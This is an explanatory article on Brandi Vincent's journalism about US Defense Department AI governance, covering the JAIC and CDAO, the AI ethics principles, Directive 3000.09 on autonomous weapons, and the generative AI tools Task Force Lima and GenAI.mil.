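# Brandi Vincent's reporting on Pentagon AI policy and military AI adoption

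## Brandi Vincent's career and her early reporting on government AI

Brandi Vincent is an American journalist who covers how the US Defense Department sets rules for, buys and uses artificial intelligence. (The Trump administration gave the department a second name, the Department of War, in September 2025.) She is a senior reporter at the trade publication DefenseScoop and earlier worked at Nextgov, a news site about federal government technology. She also covers unidentified aerial phenomena (UFOs).

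Her work is useful as a record mostly because she kept covering Pentagon AI while the department repeatedly reorganized how it managed the technology. In January 2021 she was writing about the department's first central AI office. A year later she covered the debut of its replacement, and in 2026 she was still reporting on how the military services use AI. Her archive at DefenseScoop alone has at least 69 pages of headlines. She writes news rather than commentary, so the judgments in her stories come from the officials, lawmakers and analysts she quotes.

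### Career and outlets

Vincent grew up in south Louisiana and earned a master's degree in journalism at the University of Maryland. Her first journalism jobs included news work for NBC and Snapchat, and she made a long documentary before Nextgov hired her, according to the older of her two biographies, Nextgov's *Brandi Vincent*. At Nextgov she became defense technology correspondent and produced the podcast *Critical Update*. The same biography lists the 2020 Jesse H. Neal Award for Best News Coverage, a trade press prize, and a 2021 Paul Miller Washington fellowship from the National Press Foundation. Her current biography, DefenseScoop's *Brandi Vincent*, instead lists Best New Journalist at the 2024 Defence Media Awards, which she received after covering federal technology for at least four years.

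She moved to DefenseScoop in 2022. The site belongs to Scoop News Group, a Washington media company that also publishes FedScoop and CyberScoop. It is a trade publication that covers the Defense Department for the military officers and civilian officials who work there and the contractors who sell to it. It is free to read, carries advertising, and promotes conferences such as DefenseTalks, whose 2024 program included AI in defense.

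Vincent writes for DefenseScoop readers, who treat a staff memo or a change in who reports to whom as news. General newspapers seldom cover these, but a good deal of AI policy takes shape in such documents. However, the officials she quotes belong to the same small community as her publisher's readers, advertisers and conference speakers, which is a reason to look at who else she asked. Her work has also depended on reporting in person. In September 2024 she traveled with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin when he met his British and Australian counterparts in London, according to DefenseScoop posts that Lightnews (2024) mirrored.

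Nextgov had a similar readership. Careers in Government's profile *Nextgov* describes it as a resource for "federal technology decision makers." Some of Vincent's early stories appear twice because Nextgov shared articles with its sister sites Defense One, Route Fifty and Government Executive, whose editors often changed the headlines. For instance, Nextgov's headline for a story about a request for public comment on emerging technology names the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the headline on Route Fifty's author page, *Brandi Vincent*, does not.

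### The offices and the 2020 principles

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), its first central AI office, in 2018 to speed the adoption of AI across the military services. In 2022 the new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC and took over department-wide work on data and AI. The CDAO has used the name Super Intelligence Office (SIO) since autumn 2026, though the name does not mean that it has built superintelligent AI.

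In February 2020, while the JAIC was still young, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent months developing them and had consulted AI experts, current and former defense leaders and the public, as MilitarySpot (2021) reported. In brief, they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
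- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people who work with a system understand the technology, and can audit its data sources, design and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior in a system and can disengage or switch off one that shows it.

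These are broad commitments. "Appropriate" judgment, for example, could mean a great deal or very little depending on who defines it, and the list doesn't specify which tests a program manager should run or when to stop a purchase. The JAIC's job was to provide that guidance. Its ethics chief, Alka Patel, argued in a January 2021 post, *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, that many of the principles rest on sound engineering practice. She added that the department also had to look at its culture and at how it passed difficult decisions upward. The JAIC called the whole effort Responsible AI, and Vincent's first substantial story on the subject began from this post.

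### The JAIC's plans for "responsible AI literacy"

The story is Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists it under January 12, 2021 and names Vincent as the journalist. She drew on the JAIC's post and the new National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Congress had just passed the act over President Trump's veto. She also separately questioned Patel and Megan Lamberth, a research associate at the think tank who had published an analysis of the JAIC's early ethics work.

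Her account of 2020 shows how early this work was. The JAIC had produced a model card, a short document that describes a trained AI model so that others can trace how it was developed. It had set up a department-wide Responsible AI subcommittee that met monthly, and had begun to work the principles into its procurement process. It had also run a pilot program called Responsible AI Champions, in which 15 people in different jobs learned the principles and looked for ways to apply them.

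Patel told Vincent that a second Champions pilot would start in the spring, this time outside the JAIC, with similar goals and a different format. Patel wanted a network of champions throughout the department who could advise their colleagues and report back on what future policy should include. "We are trying to create muscle memory," Patel said. The JAIC was also planning a Responsible AI strategy and implementation document, which the department published in 2022. Patel described it as department-wide guidance that the components, meaning the military services and defense agencies, could carry out according to their own resources and ways of working.

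Nearly all of this was education. Patel said the primary focus was on awareness of the principles. When Vincent asked about firmer policies, Patel called it premature to discuss details and promised more "in the coming months." Fifteen champions is a very small start for an organization the size of the Defense Department, and the article gives no target for how many people the training should reach. It also gives no way for an outsider to tell whether the training had changed any system.

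The JAIC's post didn't indicate whether its ethics policy team would grow in 2021, so Vincent asked, and Patel declined to discuss hiring. The exchange takes up two sentences of the article, but staffing is one of the few concrete measures of how seriously an office takes a task like this. The question soon became more pressing. Before the end of the year, Patel had left for the private sector and the Pentagon was looking for a new Responsible AI lead, according to an unbylined story summary in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence* listing.

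The law strengthened the plans somewhat. Patel pointed Vincent to Section 233 of the NDAA, which ordered the defense secretary to create a board of advisers for the JAIC with ethics among its duties. Section 235 called for an assessment of whether the Pentagon could buy ethically developed AI from companies. Lamberth noted that the JAIC would now report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and could make its own purchases, an authority its leaders had long requested.

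Lamberth's main warning was that the JAIC might struggle to acquire and field AI quickly and at scale while making sure the systems were safe, reliable and secure. The new purchasing authority made the problem more immediate because, by Lamberth's account, it would affect how fast the JAIC could move. Lamberth saw the emphasis on ethics as a chance for the United States to lead its allies in setting standards, and did not think it should count as a constraint. Lamberth seemed surest that the department itself would be an obstacle, calling it "a massive, massive bureaucracy" in which some staff would resist AI simply because they did not know much about it.

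The article establishes what the JAIC had done and was promising in January 2021, and which parts of the new law affected it. The warning about speed and safety is a forecast by one analyst, Lamberth, who was generally friendly to the project and called the plans "a good start." She did not name a program that had already put speed ahead of safety. Vincent quoted no critic of military AI and nobody from the services that would have to apply the principles. The story is a very good baseline for later promises but offers little evidence that the principles were working, though the effort was less than a year old.

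A few months later, a departing official gave some support to Lamberth's point about resistance. Defense One's author page *Brandi Vincent* lists a story on the departure of Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first software chief, who had led a Pentagon-wide effort to build security into software development. Chaillan said the decision to leave was partly because of a lack of support from senior leaders. One official's complaint cannot show how common the problem was, but it adds an insider's account to Lamberth's outside view of the bureaucracy.

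### Data for AI, and the commission behind a bill

In November 2021, Vincent reported in Defense One's *Lawmakers Push DOD to Share its Data* (2021) that Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, had introduced a bill for a pilot program of data libraries. Under the program, the Pentagon would sort parts of its datasets and make them readily available to the public, in the hope of speeding up work on software and AI. The House had a companion text. Supporters hoped to attach the measure to the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, but the outcome was undecided when she wrote.

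Rosen and Portman said they had based the bill on a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Nextgov version of the story, which CompTIA reposted. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Directs DoD to Share Data for AI Advancement* also traced the bill to the commission. Congress created the independent commission to advise lawmakers and the president. It had found that government technologists were regularly denied tools that their counterparts in private companies take for granted, such as software libraries and curated datasets.

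The commission complained that people inside government could not get the tools they needed. The bill would open the department's data to outsiders as well, on the theory that companies with accurate military data would build products better suited to military needs. That may be right, but it is a different remedy, and it raises the question of which defense datasets anyone can safely publish.

### Intelligence and civilian agencies

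Vincent's early work also covered parts of government far from the Pentagon's AI office. For Defense One, she reported on a program at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US spy agencies. The program aimed to develop AI that could identify a text's author from features of the writing. According to the article's summary, the technology might one day help fight disinformation and human trafficking. It could presumably also identify anonymous writers who aren't suspected of a crime.

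Her civilian stories often covered modest, practical uses of AI. One described a deal worth roughly $10 million between Google and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to improve weather forecasts with AI, which included hands-on training for staff at both. She wrote twice about plans for self-driving shuttles at Yellowstone National Park. Her stories on surveillance and identity dealt more directly with policy. After the 2020 election, she reported that Microsoft, IBM and other companies were pressing President-elect Biden on several issues, including the use of biometrics in surveillance. She also followed House bills to modernize how the government verifies identity online.

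### The end of the JAIC

By early 2022, Vincent regularly covered the Pentagon's AI programs and infrastructure. She reported on a new operating system meant to bring AI to the battlefield faster, a project of the JAIC's eight-month-old AI and Data Accelerator. She and Lauren C. Williams reported another delay to the department-wide $9 billion cloud contract, which was to supply the services with shared computing power. Officials said they had underestimated how long it would take to review four companies' bids. The delay also affected AI work, because large AI systems need that kind of computing power. In a later article on the contract, an official told Vincent that every new delay should alarm anyone worried about competition with China.

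Around the same time, she reported the arrival of the CDAO, using two memos that clarified its goals. The department wanted one office to coordinate AI work that many others had been doing separately, and to "move faster," the same ambition that had worried Lamberth a year earlier. At the end of 2022 Vincent, by then at DefenseScoop, published a review of the CDAO's first-year accomplishments.

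## Her reporting on responsible-AI rules and autonomous weapons

A few weeks after Vincent's review of the CDAO's first year, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its main policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. The directive dates from 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version, which took effect on January 25, 2023. The text is public, but Vincent has mostly reported on how the department applies it, which is harder to find out. Her stories are difficult to follow without a rough knowledge of how the directive works.

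### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it can handle other tasks itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them for the operator, timing the shot and homing in at the end. A specific group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that hunts by itself for any tank of a certain model is autonomous because that category is too broad. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised," meaning they choose their own targets but a person can stop an attack.

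The distinction can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless they fall under an exemption. Before formal development, when a program leaves prototyping and enters the acquisition system, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review the design and plans to check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must stay within the time and area its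 commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions. The program also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The second approval comes before the military fields the weapon (makes it available for operational use). For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place, and the officials need evidence as well as plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

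Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the department's ordinary testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
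- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the statutory notification requirements for these waivers.

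The 2023 version also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing and legal offices, the CDAO and the Joint Staff. It advises the services on whether a planned weapon needs senior review and assembles the paperwork for the officials who decide. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, indicated in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* that the group does not make decisions itself. Experts told Breaking Defense that the group and a new flowchart had turned an amorphous process into a procedure people could follow. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light.

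### The missing "human in the loop"

The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which a person can exercise before the weapon chooses a target. It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although people often describe it as a promise to keep one there. Horowitz (2025), whose office rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with computer vision and can't be called back. On this reading, the human judgment lies in the decision to launch. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, is an older autonomous weapon. Its operator switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. It needs no senior review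 because it is purely defensive.

The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and it doesn't limit research, prototyping or experiments. Horowitz was also correcting people who thought that it banned such weapons. He argues that these misunderstandings hold back useful weapons because developers fear rules that don't exist.

The confusion persists inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This misstates the rule, though it may fairly describe what US forces do.

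### What officials would tell her about the reviews

Vincent's story of October 27, 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, is a good example of her method. Over several months DefenseScoop put much the same questions to different officials, at two conferences and by email. Had any autonomous weapon been through the review, and had the military approved any for use? Vincent, with a contribution from her colleague Jon Harper, then set the replies against what the department had been willing to disclose earlier. With two answers that her story does not include, from 2022 and January 2023, the sequence runs as follows:

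- **March 2019:** A Pentagon spokesperson stated that no weapon had yet needed the senior review.
- **2022:** Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the complete review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.
- **January 30, 2023:** Five days after the update, an official told a briefing for civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which took notes.
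- **Summer 2023:** Horowitz told DefenseScoop that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems, but would not comment on any particular one.
- **August 2023:** A senior official who worked on autonomy and AI said "We have started that process," but was unsure how much more could be shared because the matter was "not unclassified."
- **September 2023 and after:** A spokesperson twice declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and the second time had nothing to add about systems that had gone through it.

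Vincent called this a "seemingly de facto standard" of silence. The hedge is justified, since she asked whether not commenting was official policy and got no answer, nor any explicit reason for the silence. The spokesperson's standard line, that the department does not comment on particular weapons, doesn't really address her question. Officials could have said whether any weapon had been through the review without identifying one, as they did in 2019 and 2022.

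The story makes a strong case that the Pentagon became less open about its reviews after the update. It does not show that the Pentagon had approved an autonomous weapon, or even that one had entered review. The August remark is the most suggestive, but "that process" could refer to setting up the new procedures as easily as to a decision about an actual weapon. The Pentagon may have stopped saying "none" because that answer was no longer true, or because an office with a new procedure and a classified subject had become more cautious. The question was still open in July 2026, when Just Security noted that there were no reports of the US military deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not.

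The Pentagon said the directive lets it develop and field autonomous weapons, if it needs them, safely, responsibly and lawfully. It had announced the 2023 update as a sign of its commitment to being "a transparent global leader in establishing responsible policies." The claim of transparency is defensible in a narrow sense, because the department published the full policy, but it would not discuss how it was using the policy.

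Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. It argued that the text doesn't make clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides, that the waiver leaves a significant loophole, and that the directive rules out no weapons, including those that target people. It also argued that a new definition of "unintended engagement" might leave out attacks that harm civilians indirectly by damaging civilian infrastructure. That complaint seems overstated, because the full definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

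Horowitz and Human Rights Watch interpret the directive similarly but disagree about whether it should contain prohibitions. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control," while Horowitz replies that the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. He thinks the reviews should give people confidence in these weapons. Vincent's reporting exposes a weakness in that argument, because outsiders have little reason to be reassured by reviews when they can't learn whether any have taken place.

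### The Responsible AI Strategy and the people behind it

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022, which Alka Patel had told Vincent to expect, was meant to turn the 2020 ethical principles into tasks that offices could carry out. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to check that any AI in an autonomous weapon is consistent with the strategy, and requires the CDAO to help write "concrete, testable requirements" for it.

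Four years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), drawing on the same audit, reported that officials admitted weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the guidelines.

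The audit, which Vincent did not uncover, bears on her January 2021 question to Patel about whether the ethics team would grow. Three people can write guidance, but they seem too few to also check whether a department of this size follows it.

Independent testing may also be getting weaker. The director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programs. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

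Vincent also covered responsible AI beyond the Pentagon. DefenseScoop lists a story of hers on a US-launched "responsible AI" pledge that nearly 60 militaries had endorsed. The pledge is voluntary, and the United States has favored such commitments over a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Another of her stories covered how the Pentagon would help agencies comply with the Biden White House's new rules for AI in national security. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the document behind those rules, National Security Memorandum-25, along with its associated guidance.

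### The 90-day order to revise the directive

The same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Trump signed it on June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. The order does not specify which safeguards to keep or drop. It calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and ensure it is reliable and controllable, so the secretary could loosen or tighten the directive and claim to comply either way.

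Vincent covered the order within ten days in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The article is based on a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that DefenseScoop obtained exclusively. In the letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, doubted that the department could properly analyze the risks on such a schedule. He worried about civilian deaths and also about losing access to foreign bases. If a hastily fielded weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might restrict or withdraw American use of its bases and airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate such a weapon into causing an incident. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated staff to analyze and reduce civilian harm, and wanted answers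 by June 26.

This is a serious argument about what could go wrong, but the letter is not evidence that anyone in the Pentagon had proposed weaker reviews. The story includes no reply from the department, and Gallego told NOTUS the following week that Hegseth's office had not yet responded. Horowitz was less concerned about the revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work, and he saw a chance for Congress to require human judgment by law.

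The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 10 draft of the annual defense bill would write the existing review process into law, Liang reported. It would also require ways to stop an autonomous weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon's discretion, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive.

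The department had not yet updated the directive in late July. It appears not to have published a revised version by early December, three months past the deadline, though it may have revised the directive without releasing it. That would be a change in practice, since the department released both the 2012 and 2023 texts.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The rules matter more as the number of drones grows. In August 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose in combat) within two years. Vincent mentioned it in her October story because it seemed likely to produce weapons that would need the review. Bajak (2023) drew the same connection for the Associated Press a month later in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

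Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons and noted that the military had used autonomy in ship defenses for decades. Both points are consistent with the directive, which doesn't cover unarmed drones and requires no senior review for armed drones whose operators pick every target. But they don't establish whether any Replicator drone needed such a review, and Vincent had no way to find out because the department was silent about reviews.

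Replicator's two-year period ended in 2025. A year later, Vincent was still describing "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" in the Pentagon's efforts to buy and deploy affordable drones in large numbers. The problem Replicator was supposed to solve clearly remained, though her description doesn't show how much the program delivered.

The department kept reorganizing in response. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. On September 30 he announced a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the military. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) has a slightly premature headline, since the article reports that the department still needed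 legislation and had set October 1, 2027 as its target for establishing the command. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt would prepare for the command, led by Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Two weeks later, Hegseth added that each service would set up its own component command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

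Vincent then obtained the plan itself, a one-page memo that West and Strasiser issued on November 30, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Project Agincourt had until December 4, two days after her story appeared, to send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics. It had until December 31 to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers, and the Pentagon was to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The October 1, 2027 date remained, now as the deadline for "initial operational capability."

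If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. Vincent noted that a new unified combatant command requires authorization in law, so this fallback could presumably give the organization some powers but not its full legal status. The Pentagon had not commented when she published. The memo is evidence of what the department intends to do, but not of whether it can meet the dates.

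The memo describes a mission to build drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Vincent's article does not mention Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of the directive makes the service secretaries, the head of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command developed its own weapons, it would still need the approvals, but the directive does not yet make anyone there responsible for requesting them.

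## Her reporting on generative AI tools, from Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told nearly everyone in the Defense Department to use a chatbot. Two years earlier, the department had not decided whether to adopt generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other media in response to a prompt) on a large scale. Vincent covered the change from start to finish, at first mostly through one Navy captain and later through the people who had to use the resulting tools.

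### Task Force Lima

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Task Force Lima in a Department of Defense memo dated August 10, 2023, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The temporary team inside the CDAO was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department, especially large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It could draft guidance but had no authority to publish it. Its commander, Captain M. Xavier Lugo, had a core staff of about 15 and up to 18 months to do the work.

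Vincent first interviewed Lugo for DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023). "Our mind is not necessarily made up yet," he said of whether the military would adopt the technology. Some units were already running existing models cut off from the public internet, but the task force hadn't decided whether the department should build its own. Lugo wanted companies and universities to help work out how to measure and guard against hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up.

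By November the team had collected about 180 possible uses from around the department, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. They included debugging software, summarizing documents, speeding up battle damage assessments and answering questions about personnel policy. Lugo later estimated that 60% were for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024).

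Lugo planned to set a standard for each kind of use and then determine which models were mature enough to meet it. He compared this to self-driving cars, which may be good enough for some road conditions but not others. Hicks had told reporters the week before that most commercial generative AI products were still too immature to meet the department's 2020 ethical principles. Models improved greatly over the next two years, so the later decision to give everyone a commercial product does not necessarily contradict her assessment. But it raises the question of who checked the product against the principles, and Vincent's later stories contain no answer from the Pentagon.

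Three days after the story on use cases, she reported the department's first rules in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The document was for internal use only. Sources told her that it existed, and a CDAO spokesperson then summarized four points by email:

- Components should document the risks of each use, decide which they can accept and justify the choice. The department did not ban the tools outright.
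- Nobody may enter classified or controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not secret, such as health data) into a public tool.
- People remain accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI, and should check what it produces.
- The department encourages staff to label documents that they wrote with these tools.

This is a useful account of what the department wanted people to know about its guidance. Readers couldn't compare the account with the guidance itself, and the four points don't specify how much checking is enough.

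The public tools were one security problem, and Lugo described another to Vincent in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). He explained that a model could combine harmless facts into a harmful one. A few unclassified details about a unit, for example, might together show where it will be and when. Analysts have always been able to do this by hand, but a language model can do it much faster and with far more material. It might also make the answer up, so a reader couldn't be sure whether the apparent secret was real. Lugo said he could not call his mission complete until he had written a classification guide to deal with the issue.

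Lugo also wanted staff to have somewhere to practice. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, from April 2024, describes a planned "virtual sandbox" where they could try approved tools on real defense data. Lugo called the outside world "the wild," the department "the zoo" and the sandboxes "cages." The list of possible uses for generative AI had grown to nearly 230. He was excited about future pilots telling a cockpit display what they wanted to see, but he worried about the longer term. Experts can check a model's work today because they spent years doing that work themselves. Lugo wondered whether there would still be experts in a generation or two if junior staff handed that work to a machine.

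In October 2024, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD’s plans for generative AI swirl* that Pentagon spokespeople had not granted requests to interview Lugo or a colleague since August, and had not directly answered questions about the team's final report. A spokesperson instead cited a new White House memorandum on AI and promised findings later in the year. Vincent told readers which questions had gone unanswered, as she had in her story on weapon reviews. The lack of answers doesn't show that anything had gone wrong, since the department may simply have been waiting to announce the team's replacement.

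DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* covers the December announcement of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO would lead with the Defense Innovation Unit. The cell was to test generative AI quickly and expand whatever worked. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, planned to spend $100 million on the first efforts: $35 million on four pilot projects with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available), about $40 million on contracts with small businesses, $20 million on computing power and sandboxes, and $5 million on quick experiments with users. Lugo had told Vincent nine months earlier that the sandboxes would come "soon," and Plumb now expected the first two in mid-January 2025.

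Task Force Lima's conclusions were cautious. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* advises leaders to use generative AI only for tasks it is well suited to, and calls for education and "plain-language guidance" for the people trying it. It warns that even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. It doesn't mention a finished classification guide, and lists combined unclassified facts among the problems that still needed research.

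### NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage

Before Task Force Lima finished, the Air Force already had NIPRGPT, named after the department's unclassified network, and the Army had CamoGPT. AskSage was also available. All three did roughly what a commercial chatbot does, but they were allowed to handle military data that nobody could legally paste into ChatGPT. The task force wanted the department to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT quickly because staff without a secure tool might leak information through a public one.

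Few people used the department's older generative AI tools. About 80,000 people there were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Mazol called the older tools "homebrew, bespoke models."

Vincent's stories attribute the fragmentation to disputes over data ownership, procurement problems and other complications. The department's rules probably also contributed. The 2023 guidance let each service set stricter limits than the Pentagon's. The Navy issued its own guardrails, while the Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from using web-based tools. Lugo told Vincent he had no reason to object.

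The Army also had its own plans for reducing the risks of AI, which other outlets covered. It had wanted companies to provide an "AI bill of materials," in effect a list of what went into an algorithm, so it could judge the security risks. Companies feared this would expose their intellectual property, and the Army settled for an "AI summary card," Breaking Defense reported. After a 100-day push to clear obstacles to AI, the Army began a 500-day plan that included an effort called "Break AI" and another called "Counter AI," which dealt with adversaries' systems, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*.

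Swanson (2024) illustrates the reason for such caution in *The Calculus of Caution*, an article for the Army's acquisition magazine. Swanson describes dutifully following GPS directions to a company's office and ending up in an elementary school parking lot.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, people across the department logged in to their work computers and found a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. The pop-up advertised GenAI.mil, a new portal to commercial models that began with Google's Gemini. In a memo the same day, Hegseth ordered everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately."

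Nine days later, Vincent and her colleague Drew F. Lawrence reported users' views of the launch in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. They spoke to current and former defense personnel, from senior officials to junior troops, and to people in industry. Most asked for anonymity because they didn't have permission to talk to the press and feared retaliation.

A senior Army official recalled that people in the office had wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth's video and memo settled that worry but left most other concerns unresolved. Sources said the department had banned uploading personal data but had released no comprehensive guide or formal training. Users also said the portal accepted controlled unclassified information, a category that includes some personal data, so the ban could easily confuse a newcomer. Several people wanted to know who could see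 their prompts and whether the companies would train models on them.

A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for. "It has literally been shoved into our face," he said. His decision was reasonable, because people had been ordered to use the tool without being told what to do with it. Task Force Lima had recommended education and plain guidance a year earlier, but the people Vincent and Lawrence interviewed had seen neither.

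Others liked it. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't considered. He drafted an outline first and told the model exactly what he wanted, and he warned that people must check the results. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had provided, if not the best. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans from it, though they lacked doctrinal terms and included some generic filler.

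Most of the uses were administrative, such as award packages, emails and performance reviews. The harder cases were also paperwork, like the risk assessment a unit fills in before a day at the rifle range, where a mistake could get someone hurt. Some people also worried that troops would stop learning to write and do such tasks themselves, which is Lugo's concern about future experts applied to more ordinary work.

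#### The objection to web-sourced answers

The most technical complaint concerned retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training. With RAG, the software first searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on those passages, often with citations. This tends to make answers more reliable if the collection is good.

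A defense official who knew the department's earlier tools said those tools drew on collections that users had built for particular purposes. GenAI.mil appeared to draw by default on stored copies of web pages. Users could turn this off, but without training they wouldn't know that the setting existed or why it mattered. The official called the arrangement "catastrophic for accuracy in any context."

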